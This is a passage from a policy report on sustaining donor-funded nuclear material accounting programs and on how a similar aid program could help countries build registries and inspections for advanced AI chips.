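In 2006 the National Research Council proposed a $500 million fund to pay for improvements at Russian sites over ten years. The United States would contribute $200 million, other members of the G8 group of large economies another $200 million, and Russia $100 million in cash. The fund would not pay for guards or routine maintenance, so the sites would still have to find that money elsewhere. The council also suggested sharing the cost of developing the national accounting system.

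The proposal would have given Russia more control and a financial stake. Its weakness was that it left out the routine costs that the poorest institutes had the most trouble paying. It was also hard to tell how much Russia was already contributing, because there were no public estimates of what its sites spent on protection and accounting.

The following example is illustrative, and all its figures are invented. A donor has given a national authority $600,000 worth of measuring instruments, which should last ten years. The host pays its own staff. Keeping the system running costs another $200,000 a year:

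- $60,000 for repairs and calibration
- $30,000 for spare parts and supplies
- $30,000 for software support
- $20,000 for training and testing
- $60,000 set aside to replace the instruments

The host's share rises by a fifth each year:

| Year | Donor pays | Host pays | Host's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $160,000 | $40,000 | 20% |
| 2 | $120,000 | $80,000 | 40% |
| 3 | $80,000 | $120,000 | 60% |
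| 4 | $40,000 | $160,000 | 80% |
| 5 | $0 | $200,000 | 100% |
| Total | $400,000 | $600,000 | 60% |

Gradual cost sharing also reduces the host's shortfall if the donor leaves early. Suppose relations break down and the donor leaves at the end of year two. The host had expected to pay $120,000 in year three but must now pay the full $200,000, so it is $80,000 short. If the donor had promised to pay everything until the end of year four, the host would have budgeted nothing for year three and would be $200,000 short.

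The replacement money is the easiest item to leave out, because nothing goes wrong for years without it. The host appears to need only $140,000 a year until the instruments wear out, when it faces a $600,000 bill, more than four times its annual budget. If the law does not let the authority save money from one year to the next, the plan should schedule one or two instrument replacements every year instead.

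The host's costs may be lower than the donor's. Smith and colleagues had four Russian research sites estimate their operating costs. The sites estimated lower costs for the period when Russia would pay, because they paid their workers less than American contracts did. Imported parts would not get cheaper for that reason. The four sites mostly held material as discrete items and had fairly small inventories, so a plant that measures powders and solutions would probably need a larger budget.

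### Spare parts and people who can fit them

A repair budget is of little use if nobody nearby can do the repairs. Ellis, Gardner and Olascoaga found in *Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* that Russian vendors held almost all the technical knowledge about the more sophisticated systems, and that site electricians often could not do even routine maintenance. They worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which took part in the American program, and advised choosing technology that the host country can maintain.

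They drew many of their lessons from a regional center on the Kola Peninsula, in Russia's far north, which the Russian defense ministry had asked for in 2000. Builders finished it in 2005. It trained staff, kept spare parts and had vehicles for sending repair crews to military sites in the region. Because the sites shared the center, they needed fewer instructors and spares in total. The two countries also wrote a detailed transition plan together.

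The Kola center served naval fuel and warhead sites, and its closest equivalent in accounting would be a workshop that several authorities share. Five small countries could keep one spare detector instead of each buying its own. They would have to agree who gets it first if two detectors fail at once, and customs rules could delay it at the border. A country with only one authority could instead require the supplier to train two local technicians before the donor makes the final payment.

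### Access after the money stops

A donor has most influence over access while it is still paying, so it should agree on later checks before it installs anything. The Department of Energy did not get agreement first when it planned a video system to show whether Russian staff were following security procedures. In 2002 it bought 367 cameras and other equipment for Rosatom sites, then learned that Rosatom would not accept them. By the end of fiscal 2006 it had spent about $270,000 storing and maintaining the unused equipment.

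Less intrusive checks may be easier to agree on. Ellis and colleagues describe how two long-serving participants ended a dispute over inspections at Russian weapons storage sites by arranging a system of "assurances" in place of intrusive monitoring. NNSA officials could not travel to Ukraine to check deliveries, so contractors asked for photos or videos of the equipment in use. These can prove that a detector arrived but not that anyone has calibrated it since.

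For an accounting system, the host could send a short statement each year for five years after the last payment. The statement could give the date of the latest physical inventory, the calibration date of each instrument, the number of trained staff still in their jobs and the amount spent on upkeep. None of this would reveal how much nuclear material a site holds. The host could still exaggerate, so the agreement should also allow an occasional visit.

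Most recipients would be easier to monitor than Russia was, because IAEA inspectors keep checking their accounts. The aid agreement could let the donor see a summary of the inspectors' findings.

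## Judging whether accounting has improved

A donor that can see the inspectors' findings still has to decide what counts as an improvement. Most aid programs report mainly what they delivered. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) sums up the COMPASS pilot as 96 activities, 28 of them carried out with supporting countries. The EU's auditors found that nuclear safety aid was reported in the same way.

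### One course, three kinds of result

Suppose a donor pays for a one-week course on inventory reports, and 25 officials from one country attend. The output is the course and the 25 people who took it. That output is a fair measure of whether the contractor did its job, but not of much else.

The outcome is what the officials and their offices do differently afterwards. A year later, perhaps 18 of the 25 still work on safeguards, and 90 percent of the country's reports reach the IAEA on time, up from 50 percent.

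A course's impact is its effect on the risk that somebody diverts or steals nuclear material without anyone noticing in time. Counting diversions won't measure this, because the count would be zero for nearly every country both before and after the course. In 2023 the IAEA applied safeguards in 181 states with comprehensive agreements and found no sign that any of them had diverted declared material.

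A drill comes closer to measuring risk. With the site manager's permission, an evaluator moves one sealed container out of a store and times how long the staff take to notice. If that time drops from 11 months to three weeks once staff have taken the course, the risk of theft has probably fallen. A drill does not test for diversion by the government itself, and it takes far more effort than checking an attendance list, so most programs will have to rely on outcomes.

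### Six indicators and who holds the figures

An outsider could judge a national system fairly well from six figures, if the country agreed to release them:

| Indicator | What to count | Who has the figures | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on time | Share of accounting reports that meet the deadline | IAEA and national authority | Not by country |
| Corrections needed | Share of reports that the state later has to correct | IAEA and national authority | No |
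| Discrepancies resolved | Share of the IAEA's questions settled within 90 days | IAEA and national authority | No |
| Inspections completed | Share of the authority's own planned inspections that took place | National authority | Sometimes |
| Posts filled after three years | Share of safeguards posts held by a trained person | National authority | Rarely |
| Host's share of costs | Host's spending as a share of what the system needs | Host government and donor | Partly, in budgets |

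The IAEA already compiles some of this information. Each year it sends its board a full implementation report, with tables showing each state's record in submitting accounting reports and declarations. The public normally gets only the opening statement and a background section. At the board's June 2026 meeting, the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna asked for those two parts of the 2025 report to be released. The full 2019 report is marked for official use only, but a copy is online.

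The IAEA also recently modernized its internal "State questionnaire", which it says helps its staff assess how well national authorities and their accounting systems perform and where they need help. So the agency probably has much of the data for a proper evaluation, but outsiders cannot see it.

A national authority can get around this by releasing its own records. Yamada notes that the IAEA's online portal for declarations logs all communication with the state, so an authority that uses the portal should be able to give a donor the dates of its reports easily.

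Some of the indicators can mislead when read alone. An office can meet every deadline by sending careless reports, so timeliness is best read together with corrections. Corrections may rise in the first year because newly trained staff are finding old mistakes, which is a good sign. An authority that completes all its inspections and never finds an error may not be checking thoroughly.

The cost indicator should measure the host's spending as a share of the full yearly cost of keeping the system running. Measuring it as a share of actual spending would be misleading, because once the donor has gone, the host pays 100 percent of whatever is spent, even if that is almost nothing. The seven sustainability elements used in Russia partly overlap with these indicators, but a site could score well on them and still send the national authority wrong figures.

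### What the IAEA reports about national authorities

The best counts are from 2019, the year before COMPASS began. As well as the 20 authorities with limited ability to check operators' figures, the IAEA listed problems with cooperation:

- In 21 states it needed extra effort to get its questions answered.
- Three states kept inspectors out of parts of declared facilities, although one of these cases was resolved during the year.
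- Five other states did not provide timely access, or the equipment or services that inspectors needed.
- About a tenth of states caused problems over inspectors' visas, and about a fifth restricted or delayed the approval of inspectors.

Some of these problems may have causes other than a weak accounting office, such as a foreign ministry that delays visas.

Late declarations under additional protocols were a chronic problem. In 2019, 18 states sent theirs significantly late, and ten of them had done so before. In every year from 2013 to 2019, the IAEA found problems with these declarations in more than 30 percent of the states with a protocol in force. Basic accounting reports were going somewhat better, as the number of states on the full regime that failed to send everything had fallen for three years in a row. After decades of courses and advice, the IAEA saw "only modest improvements"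 in the effectiveness of national authorities.

It is much harder to tell what has happened since. The statement for 2023 describes the same weaknesses as in 2019, almost word for word, but does not give the number of states that have them. The figures that are public mostly concern treaties and the IAEA's own conclusions:

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States on the original small quantities protocol | 32 | 21 | 13 (June) |
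| NPT states with no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force | 10 | 4 | 3 (June) |
| States with the "broader conclusion" | 69 | 74 | 75 |
| Authorities with limited ability to check operators' figures | 20 | Not public | Not public |
| Material balance areas with poor measurements or accounting practice | 21 | Not public | Not public |

The legal position has clearly improved. It improved again in 2026, when Guinea and Somalia brought agreements into force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). But a state can still send its reports late after signing a better protocol.

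The IAEA's broader conclusion is a poor measure of whether COMPASS worked. It is a finding that all nuclear material in a state has remained in peaceful use, including any the state might not have declared, and the IAEA draws it only for states with an additional protocol. Guatemala, Malaysia, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia were in the COMPASS pilot, and none had the broader conclusion in 2019 or 2023. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia could not have received it however good their accounts were, because they had no additional protocol in force. Over the same period, Nicaragua, Nigeria, Paraguay and the United Arab Emirates gained it without being in COMPASS.

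Even the number of states for which the IAEA draws a conclusion can be a misleading measure of accounting quality. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA drew one for all 189 states where it applied safeguards in 2023, but for only 175 of 190 in 2024. The number fell because the IAEA had stopped drawing conclusions for the 15 states still on the original small quantities protocol, not because any state's accounts had got worse.

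The public record cannot show whether national authorities perform better than they did in 2020. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the head of IAEA safeguards had cited completing the first regular COMPASS cycle as a sign of progress. Completing a cycle is an output, and the IAEA's planned long-term evaluation would need to measure outcomes.

### Why better accounts are hard to credit to aid

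Even if the IAEA published everything, it would be hard to tell which improvements came from aid. Bangladesh has had help from COMPASS and Japan's ISCN while preparing to run its first nuclear power plant. According to GAO, the United States, 22 other countries and the European Commission have programs that support IAEA safeguards. Several of these donors also help national authorities directly. If Bangladesh's on-time reporting rose by ten percentage points, three donors could each claim the whole increase.

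A new nuclear power plant would change a country's nuclear accounting even without donor training. A country that is about to receive reactor fuel has to hire regulators, and the plant's operator needs people who can account for the fuel. Much of the money for these staff comes with the reactor project.

States also select themselves for help. In 2019 the IAEA began with 19 states that had never sent either their initial inventory report or their first additional protocol declarations. By the time of its report, one had sent the inventory and another the declarations. For the next stage, which became COMPASS, the IAEA turned to states with at least one nuclear facility "that express an interest in participating". This is a sensible use of limited money, because a reluctant government may waste it. But a government that volunteers has probably already decided to improve, and might have improved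 somewhat without help.

Picking the worst performers causes a different problem. A state that has never sent a report can only stay the same or get better. If a donor chooses states because they had an unusually bad year, many of them will do better the next year without any help.

Saudi Arabia shows how hard it can be to credit a change to one program. It gave up its original small quantities protocol in 2024, about a year after the COMPASS pilot ended, and the pilot may well have helped it prepare. But it was also planning its first reactor, and the IAEA was pressing every state on the original text to change. Of the 17 states that left that text between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, only Saudi Arabia and Bolivia were ever in COMPASS. The other 15 may have had different help, but they did not need COMPASS to take this step.

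### Comparing early and late entrants

When a program has more suitable applicants than places, the agency running it can test its effect fairly cheaply. Suppose eight states qualify for COMPASS and the IAEA can help four at a time. The IAEA draws lots to decide which four start now and which start in three years. When they apply, all eight agree that the IAEA may use their reporting data from that day on. The waiting states can still attend ordinary courses.

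After three years, the IAEA compares the two groups just before the waiting states begin. Say that on-time reporting in the early group has risen from 55 to 85 percent, and in the waiting group from 55 to 70 percent. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the program with 30 points. The waiting states gained 15 points without it, so a better estimate is:

$$(85 - 55) - (70 - 55) = 15 \text{ percentage points}$$

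Eight states is a small sample, but a clear result would still be informative. There are 70 ways to choose four states out of eight, so if the program made no difference, the chance that the four drawn first would also be the four that improved most is only 1 in 70. If the result were mixed, the IAEA would have to combine results from several cycles before drawing a conclusion.

A lottery should not delay urgent help. If an applicant expects reactor fuel next year, the IAEA should admit it immediately and leave it out of the comparison. The IAEA would also need to record any help that other donors give. A waiting state may ask the United States or Japan for help instead, which would make COMPASS look less useful than it is.

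This test is better at showing whether a program worked than whether the results lasted. Once the waiting states also receive help, no unassisted group remains for comparison. The IAEA could still follow the early group for another three years to see whether any improvement in its reporting lasts.

COMPASS has accidentally made a rough version of such a test possible. The IAEA could compare how reporting changed during the pilot in the seven states that took part and in the four that joined later, and publish only the group averages. Nobody assigned these states at random, and Saudi Arabia and Cameroon have little in common, so the result would be weak evidence, but still better than a count of activities.

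### A country that met every delivery target

Consider an invented country with a research reactor and a few university stores. A donor runs a three-year program there with four targets: hold six courses, train 25 officials, install accounting software and deliver two radiation detectors. The contractor meets all four on time. The six indicators, each measured over a year, look like this:

| Indicator | Before aid | Last year of aid | Three years later |
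|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on time | 12 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Reports needing correction | 8 of 24 | 3 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| IAEA questions settled within 90 days | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 9 |
| National inspections completed | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards posts held by trained staff | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Host's spending, against $200,000 a year needed | $40,000 (20%) | $40,000 (20%) | $70,000 (35%) |

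The donor topped up the salaries of three of the five officials. All three left within a year of the last payment, and nobody had trained their replacements. The software license ran out the following year, so the two remaining trained officials went back to a spreadsheet. They also had little time for inspections. An evaluator who visited in the last year of aid, before these problems appeared, would have written a glowing report.

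Five of the six indicators had improved greatly by the end of the program, but the last row showed a warning sign: the government was spending exactly what it had spent before. It later added $30,000 a year, which is real progress, but it was still $130,000 short. If the donor had tied part of its final year's funding to the host's budget, it might have discovered the problem while it could still act.

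The aid may still have helped. Suppose a similar neighbor received no aid, and its on-time reports fell from 12 of 24 to 7 of 24 over the same six years as experienced officials retired. The program may then have prevented a similar decline in the aided country, though the IAEA still receives nearly half of that country's reports late.

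## What an aid program for AI chip accounting would need

A donor that helped a country account for its AI chips would face many of the problems that nuclear donors faced, with much less law to build on. Compute accounting means keeping a verified national record of how many advanced AI chips a country has, where they are and who holds them. Some companies and exporters already have to report on their chips, but those requirements fall well short of a national record.

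### What the law already requires

No treaty requires countries to account for their AI chips, and no international inspectorate checks them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a full draft treaty that would limit AI training and put large groups of chips under inspection, but acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

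The closest thing to a chip inventory requirement is a program run by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls. Since October 2024, foreign data centers that BIS has approved as "validated end users" have been able to receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The host government must also assure the United States that the technology will be safe and secure (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). But the requirement applies only to centers that join the program, and they report to the United States rather than to the country where the chips are.

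A newer American rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report them. Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand have all had foreign help with nuclear accounting, so each has at least a few officials who know how to keep this kind of record.

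Malaysia also licenses exports of advanced AI chips under its own Strategic Trade Act of 2010, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). An export license shows which chips leave legally but not how many are in the country.

Other measures are not in force or do not cover chips. The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported AI chips. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, but Avellar and Grunewald still described it as a bill that September. In January 2025, President Trump revoked an earlier order on reporting large computing clusters. The EU's AI Act sets rules for models trained with a lot of computing power, not for chip owners.

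### What the host country would have to do

Before a government can count chips, it has to define which ones to include. Malaysia largely copied the American definitions, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. These rely on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. One Malaysian category excludes chips that score below 4,800 and are not meant for data centers. Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a reference point, scores 15,824. Copying saves a small ministry a lot of work, but the list goes out of date whenever the United States changes its definitions. If the register stores each chip's model, officials can apply a new threshold without asking every company for its records again.

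Next, the government licenses the sites that hold these chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A country could start with a higher limit, but it should not exempt universities, because C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, lists university purchases among the ways restricted chips still reach China. The license can set out the site's accounting duties, much as Malaysia's nuclear regulator does in its license conditions.

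The site then records each chip's serial number and owner, and reports every transfer. This is hard because a chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a small reseller before anyone installs it. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that a single body know each chip's intended location, however many times it changes hands. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, which would give each seller a reason to report the sale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes verified decommissioning, so that nobody can report a working chip as decommissioned and then resell it.

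Inspectors compare the register with the chips in the building. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors obtain the inventory list, rack map and shipping logs before the visit, then check a random sample of serial numbers on site. Finally, somebody has to resolve any differences. The law should give the operator a deadline for explaining a missing chip and let the regulator demand repair records, sales contracts and customs papers.

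### An inventory of 50,500 chips

Suppose a data center starts the year with 40,000 chips, receives 12,000 and removes 1,500. The figures are invented.

$$40{,}000 + 12{,}000 - 1{,}500 = 50{,}500$$

Staff then go through the building and find 50,380 chips, 120 fewer than the records show, so they have to trace the missing 120. The calculation is the same as for nuclear material, but this is item accounting, so measurement error can't explain the difference.

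Each server holds eight chips, so 120 chips are 15 servers. Repair records show that nine servers went back to the manufacturer and nobody entered the removal. A clerk entered another four twice when they arrived. That explains 104 chips and leaves two servers, or 16 chips, that nobody can account for. They are only 0.03 percent of the inventory, but if they are H100s they are worth about half a million dollars.

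The count has to compare serial numbers as well as totals. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of hardware faults. At that rate, a site with 50,000 chips would swap about 225 a year. A swap leaves the total unchanged, so a thief could take a working chip and leave a broken one in its place without changing the count.

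### How many chips an inspector needs to check

An inspector who cannot examine 50,500 chips can pick some at random from the register and ask to see them. If 1 percent are missing, the chance that a check of 300 finds at least one gap is:

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The size of the site hardly matters. An inspector would need about 290 chips at a site with 5,000 and about 300 at a site with 500,000. What matters much more is how small a loss the inspector wants to find:

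| Chips missing from 50,500 | Share | Chance that a check of 300 finds a gap | Check needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.03% | 9% | About 8,600 |
| 120 | 0.24% | 51% | About 1,250 |
| 505 | 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 758 | 1.5% | 99% | About 200 |

The last row shows how many H100s reach the 12 million TPP threshold in the new American rule on remote use. Random checks are therefore good at finding losses on that scale but poor at finding the two missing servers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough, because training a leading model takes a great many chips. That is right for one large diversion, but the argument is weaker if smugglers take a few servers from each of a hundred sites.

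The inspector has to draw the sample from the register, because a chip picked from the racks can't be missing. A separate sample from the racks can find chips that nobody declared. The inspector should also spread the register sample across servers. If thieves take whole servers, and the inspector saves time by reading all eight chips in each of 38 servers, the chance of finding a 1 percent loss falls from 95 to about 32 percent.

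Third, a label is weak evidence that a chip is present. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged scheme, in which non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that were already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. All 300 stickers could have been correct even though the servers were missing. Inspectors should therefore ask for some of the chips to be switched on and verify their identity using the cryptographic key that each one contains.

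Chips can also help verify their own location between inspections. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of the server. CSET considers this the most practical method when physical inspections follow up on its leads, but warns that its shortcomings, such as being unable to locate a chip in a warehouse, have had too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, so a small country should share one rather than build its own.

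### Testing the nuclear comparison

The comparison with nuclear safeguards works best for the chip registry. Ansari writes that tracking chips from factory to disposal resembles nuclear material accountancy. Ansari rates physical inspection as feasible now and a registry as feasible in the near term. Because few factories make advanced chips, a registry could start with reliable production figures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for enforcing AI agreements, seven of which include a chip location registry.

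Existing chips are harder to account for. The IAEA checks whether a state's declarations are correct and complete, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that financial audits use the same standard. Accounting for chips is far from complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. That project looked only for large sites, so a government with legal powers should be able to locate a larger share of the chips in its own country. Satellites may miss sites that draw less than about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s.

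Chips also move and age faster than reactor fuel. A fuel assembly may spend years in one reactor and then decades in storage, while a company can replace a generation of chips in a few years. In the invented data center, nearly a quarter of the chips arrived during the year, so a yearly paper return would soon be out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that factories make millions of these chips a year and that they are easy to carry, so tracking has to be automated.

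A bigger difference is that chips, unlike uranium, can be used from another country. A company can rent chips in Malaysia from anywhere. American export controls long did not cover this. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that gap. It requires a license to export chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

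A host country could therefore have a perfect chip inventory and still not know who was using the chips or what for. It could also ask operators to log their workloads, but this evidence is much weaker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says an operator could probably fake a simple workload log and the basic chip measurements that go with it. A chip count also wouldn't show what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of material, while AI capabilities have no equivalent. An aid program should promise only to account for the hardware.

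The operator will usually know far more than the regulator, which is also a problem for some nuclear authorities. It may be worse for chips, because the operators are among the richest companies in the world and even rich governments rely on much of what they report. Ansari found that the EU, Britain and the United States had all relied on self-reported figures for the computing power used in training, with no independent technical way to verify them.

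Chip accounting also lacks an agreed bargain between host countries and exporters. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that countries without nuclear weapons accepted safeguards partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. A chip program could offer a similar exchange, since host countries want chips and exporters want to know where the chips go. But so far, the United States has mainly attached conditions to its own exports.

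### A five-year program

The following program is illustrative. It assumes a country with several large data centers, a trade ministry that already handles export permits, and no chip register.

| Part | When | Nuclear result behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Year 1 | American instruments reached Russia years before the detailed accounting rules did |
| Outside assessment | Year 1 | The IAEA finished its mission to Bolivia 15 months into a 36-month COMPASS cycle |
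| Permanent team of eight | From year 2 | Latvia's accounts suffered when its one trained official died |
| Software the host controls | Years 2 and 3 | Security concerns ruled out American accounting programs in Russia |
| Two resident advisers | Years 2 to 4 | Indonesia's regulator came to handle routine IAEA work after years of repeated American advice |
| Joint inspections | Years 3 and 4 | Japan's center took over its courses in steps, with American experts there to help |
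| Funded exit | Planned in year 1 | One Russian site's equipment fell into disrepair because nobody had a plan for maintaining it |

The law has to come first, in year 1, because without it companies don't have to hand over serial numbers. It should also protect commercial secrets, or operators will have a good excuse to refuse. The choice of agency matters too, because a ministry that wants to attract data centers may not want to penalize them. Malaysia's chip permits, for example, come from its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry.

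Meanwhile, outside specialists visit a few sites and draw up a first list from customs records, sales records and applications for large power connections. They should finish before the donor buys any software. To avoid starting from unchecked old records, as Russia's system did, the program should also pay for a physical count at every licensed site when the register opens.

**Years 2 and 3.** A team of eight might include a head, a lawyer, two people who run the register and four inspectors. At least two people should know each essential job. Keeping them will be difficult, since a data center company could easily afford to hire the whole team. Higher pay from the host's own budget would help more than a donor's salary supplement. The team could also borrow an official from the nuclear regulator for the first year, because both jobs require much the same habits of counting, reconciling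 and reporting on time.

The host should own the register's data, hold the administrator passwords and be free to hire another firm to maintain the code. It should publish the reporting format before companies build their own systems, which Russia failed to do. Deciding who should control the location servers is harder. CSET suggests that a third party certified by BIS run them. That makes sense for enforcing American law, but a host government may not want an American-approved contractor to know where every chip in the country is. The host could let the contractor run those servers and keep the register separate.

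The evidence for resident advisers is weaker than for the other parts. Neither the American visits to Indonesia nor the Swedish program in the Baltic states shows whether advisers help more if they live in the country. They probably would in chip accounting, because chips change hands every week and a new regulator will have questions more often than an adviser can visit. One of the two advisers should have run a data center, and the other should have worked as a customs or safeguards inspector.

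In the first joint inspections, the advisers lead and the local staff watch. They then swap roles, and by the end of year 4 the local team inspects alone. The donor could test the team with a drill in which an operator removes a few servers and only the head of the regulator knows in advance.

By year 5, the advisers have left and the host pays all the running costs. An outside evaluator checks outcomes, such as how many transfers companies reported on time and how many missing chips the team traced, and checks them again three years later.

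All the costs below are invented:

| Year | Running costs | Host's share of running costs | Donor's share of running costs | Donor's other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| 2 | $700,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | $1,100,000 |
| 3 | $700,000 | $450,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| 4 | $700,000 | $550,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| 5 | $700,000 | $700,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
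| Total | $2,900,000 | $2,200,000 | $700,000 | $2,750,000 |

The donor spends $3.45 million in all, mostly on the assessment, software, advisers and evaluation. The host pays every salary from the start.

Replacing donor funding should be easier than in the nuclear cases. If the 50,500 chips in the earlier example were the only ones in the country, a license fee of about $14 per chip per year would cover the $700,000. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 at 2025 prices. A university with a few grams of uranium could never have supported a nuclear regulator through fees. The law should fix the fee so that a company cannot threaten to withhold it when an inspection goes badly.

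### Who could pay

Little money is available for AI capacity-building, and the main UN efforts have other purposes. The Digital Cooperation Fund (2026), a UN trust fund, has a funding window for AI governance that supports a new UN panel on AI and a global dialogue between governments. According to the Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026), the fund had about $3.1 million available at the end of 2025, down from $4.4 million a year earlier. That would not cover the donor's part of the invented program in even one country.

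A much larger fund is only a proposal. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). A country that receives subsidized chips will need to show that it still has them, so the fund could reasonably spend a small part of its money on accounting, even though a chip register might look like an obstacle to the fund's aim of giving countries more access to AI.

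A United Nations report on voluntary financing for AI capacity-building considered releasing grants only when a recipient achieves agreed outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. This would suit a chip register, as long as the outcomes do not reward the team for leaving missing chips unreported. If grants depended on a low number of missing chips, for example, the team would have a reason not to look for any.

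The United States has the strongest motive to pay. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. But BIS is itself short of staff and money, and Avellar and Grunewald think that even the $450 million requested for fiscal 2027 would not fully close the gap. They want private auditors to do much of the checking, but the system they propose for accrediting those auditors does not exist yet.

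Research institutes could supply knowledge more easily than cash. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, and CSET both have people who study chip verification. United Nations University takes part in the Digital Cooperation Fund and might be able to host a course. But none of them has run a national register, so the program would still need people from customs services, data centers and nuclear regulators.

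A fund with several donors would probably be best, with a board that includes the host country and at least one country that does not export chips. The donors would have to coordinate better than Sweden and the United States did in Latvia.

### Is such aid premature, and whom would it serve?

A skeptic could say it makes no sense to train accountants before anyone has agreed what they should account for. There is no treaty, no standard form and no inspectorate to receive the reports. American rules have changed repeatedly, and the November rule formally withdrew most of a worldwide licensing system that BIS had issued less than two years earlier. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that the tracking proposed in the Chip Security Act is not currently viable and could do more harm than good.

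The objection is convincing against a large program or buying expensive technology now. It is weaker against a register and a small team, which need no new invention. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware. A register also has domestic uses, such as catching theft and checking customs declarations, so the money would not be wasted if no treaty followed. Starting early would also reduce delays later. Russia took more than seven years to bring in detailed nuclear accounting rules, and governments negotiating an AI agreement might not want to wait that long. It would be sensible to start with one or two countries that ask for help and decide after year 2 whether to continue.

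The objection about exporters' interests is harder to answer. Malaysia introduced its chip permit during tariff talks with the United States, and some observers saw it as a concession, according to w.media's *Malaysia imposes curbs on exports of US-origin AI chips*. On this view, "capacity-building" would mean a host country doing American enforcement work and losing Chinese customers as a result. The nuclear system partly supports this worry. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that countries without nuclear weapons have little control over how the IAEA's rules are enforced against them. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the executive council would at first consist only of the United States and China.

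The host country can benefit too. In *Trade Permit Requirement For AI Chips Shows Malaysia's Commitment To Transparency*, Khoo Mohd Sani reports an analyst's view that the permit does not directly hinder the growth of Malaysia's data centers. A stronger argument is that BIS justified the new license requirement by the risk of diversion, so a country that can show where its chips are has a better case for getting more of them.

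So far, though, none of the new requirements Morrison Foerster describes promises a country easier access in return for good national accounts. If the United States wants to fund such a program, it should say in writing what the host will get, such as faster licenses once the register has passed two outside inspections. The register should cover American-owned data centers on the same terms as everyone else's, even though their imports can be exempt from the license requirement. It should not be able to switch chips off remotely, a power Ansari expects many states to find unacceptable. The donor would receive national totals and inspection results, but the host would keep customer names to itself unless its own law allowed their release.

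Some host countries are also rich enough to pay for all of this themselves. That is a good reason to charge them, but not to refuse them help if they lack expertise. A rich host could pay the invented program's full $5.65 million cost and ask other governments only to lend it experienced people.
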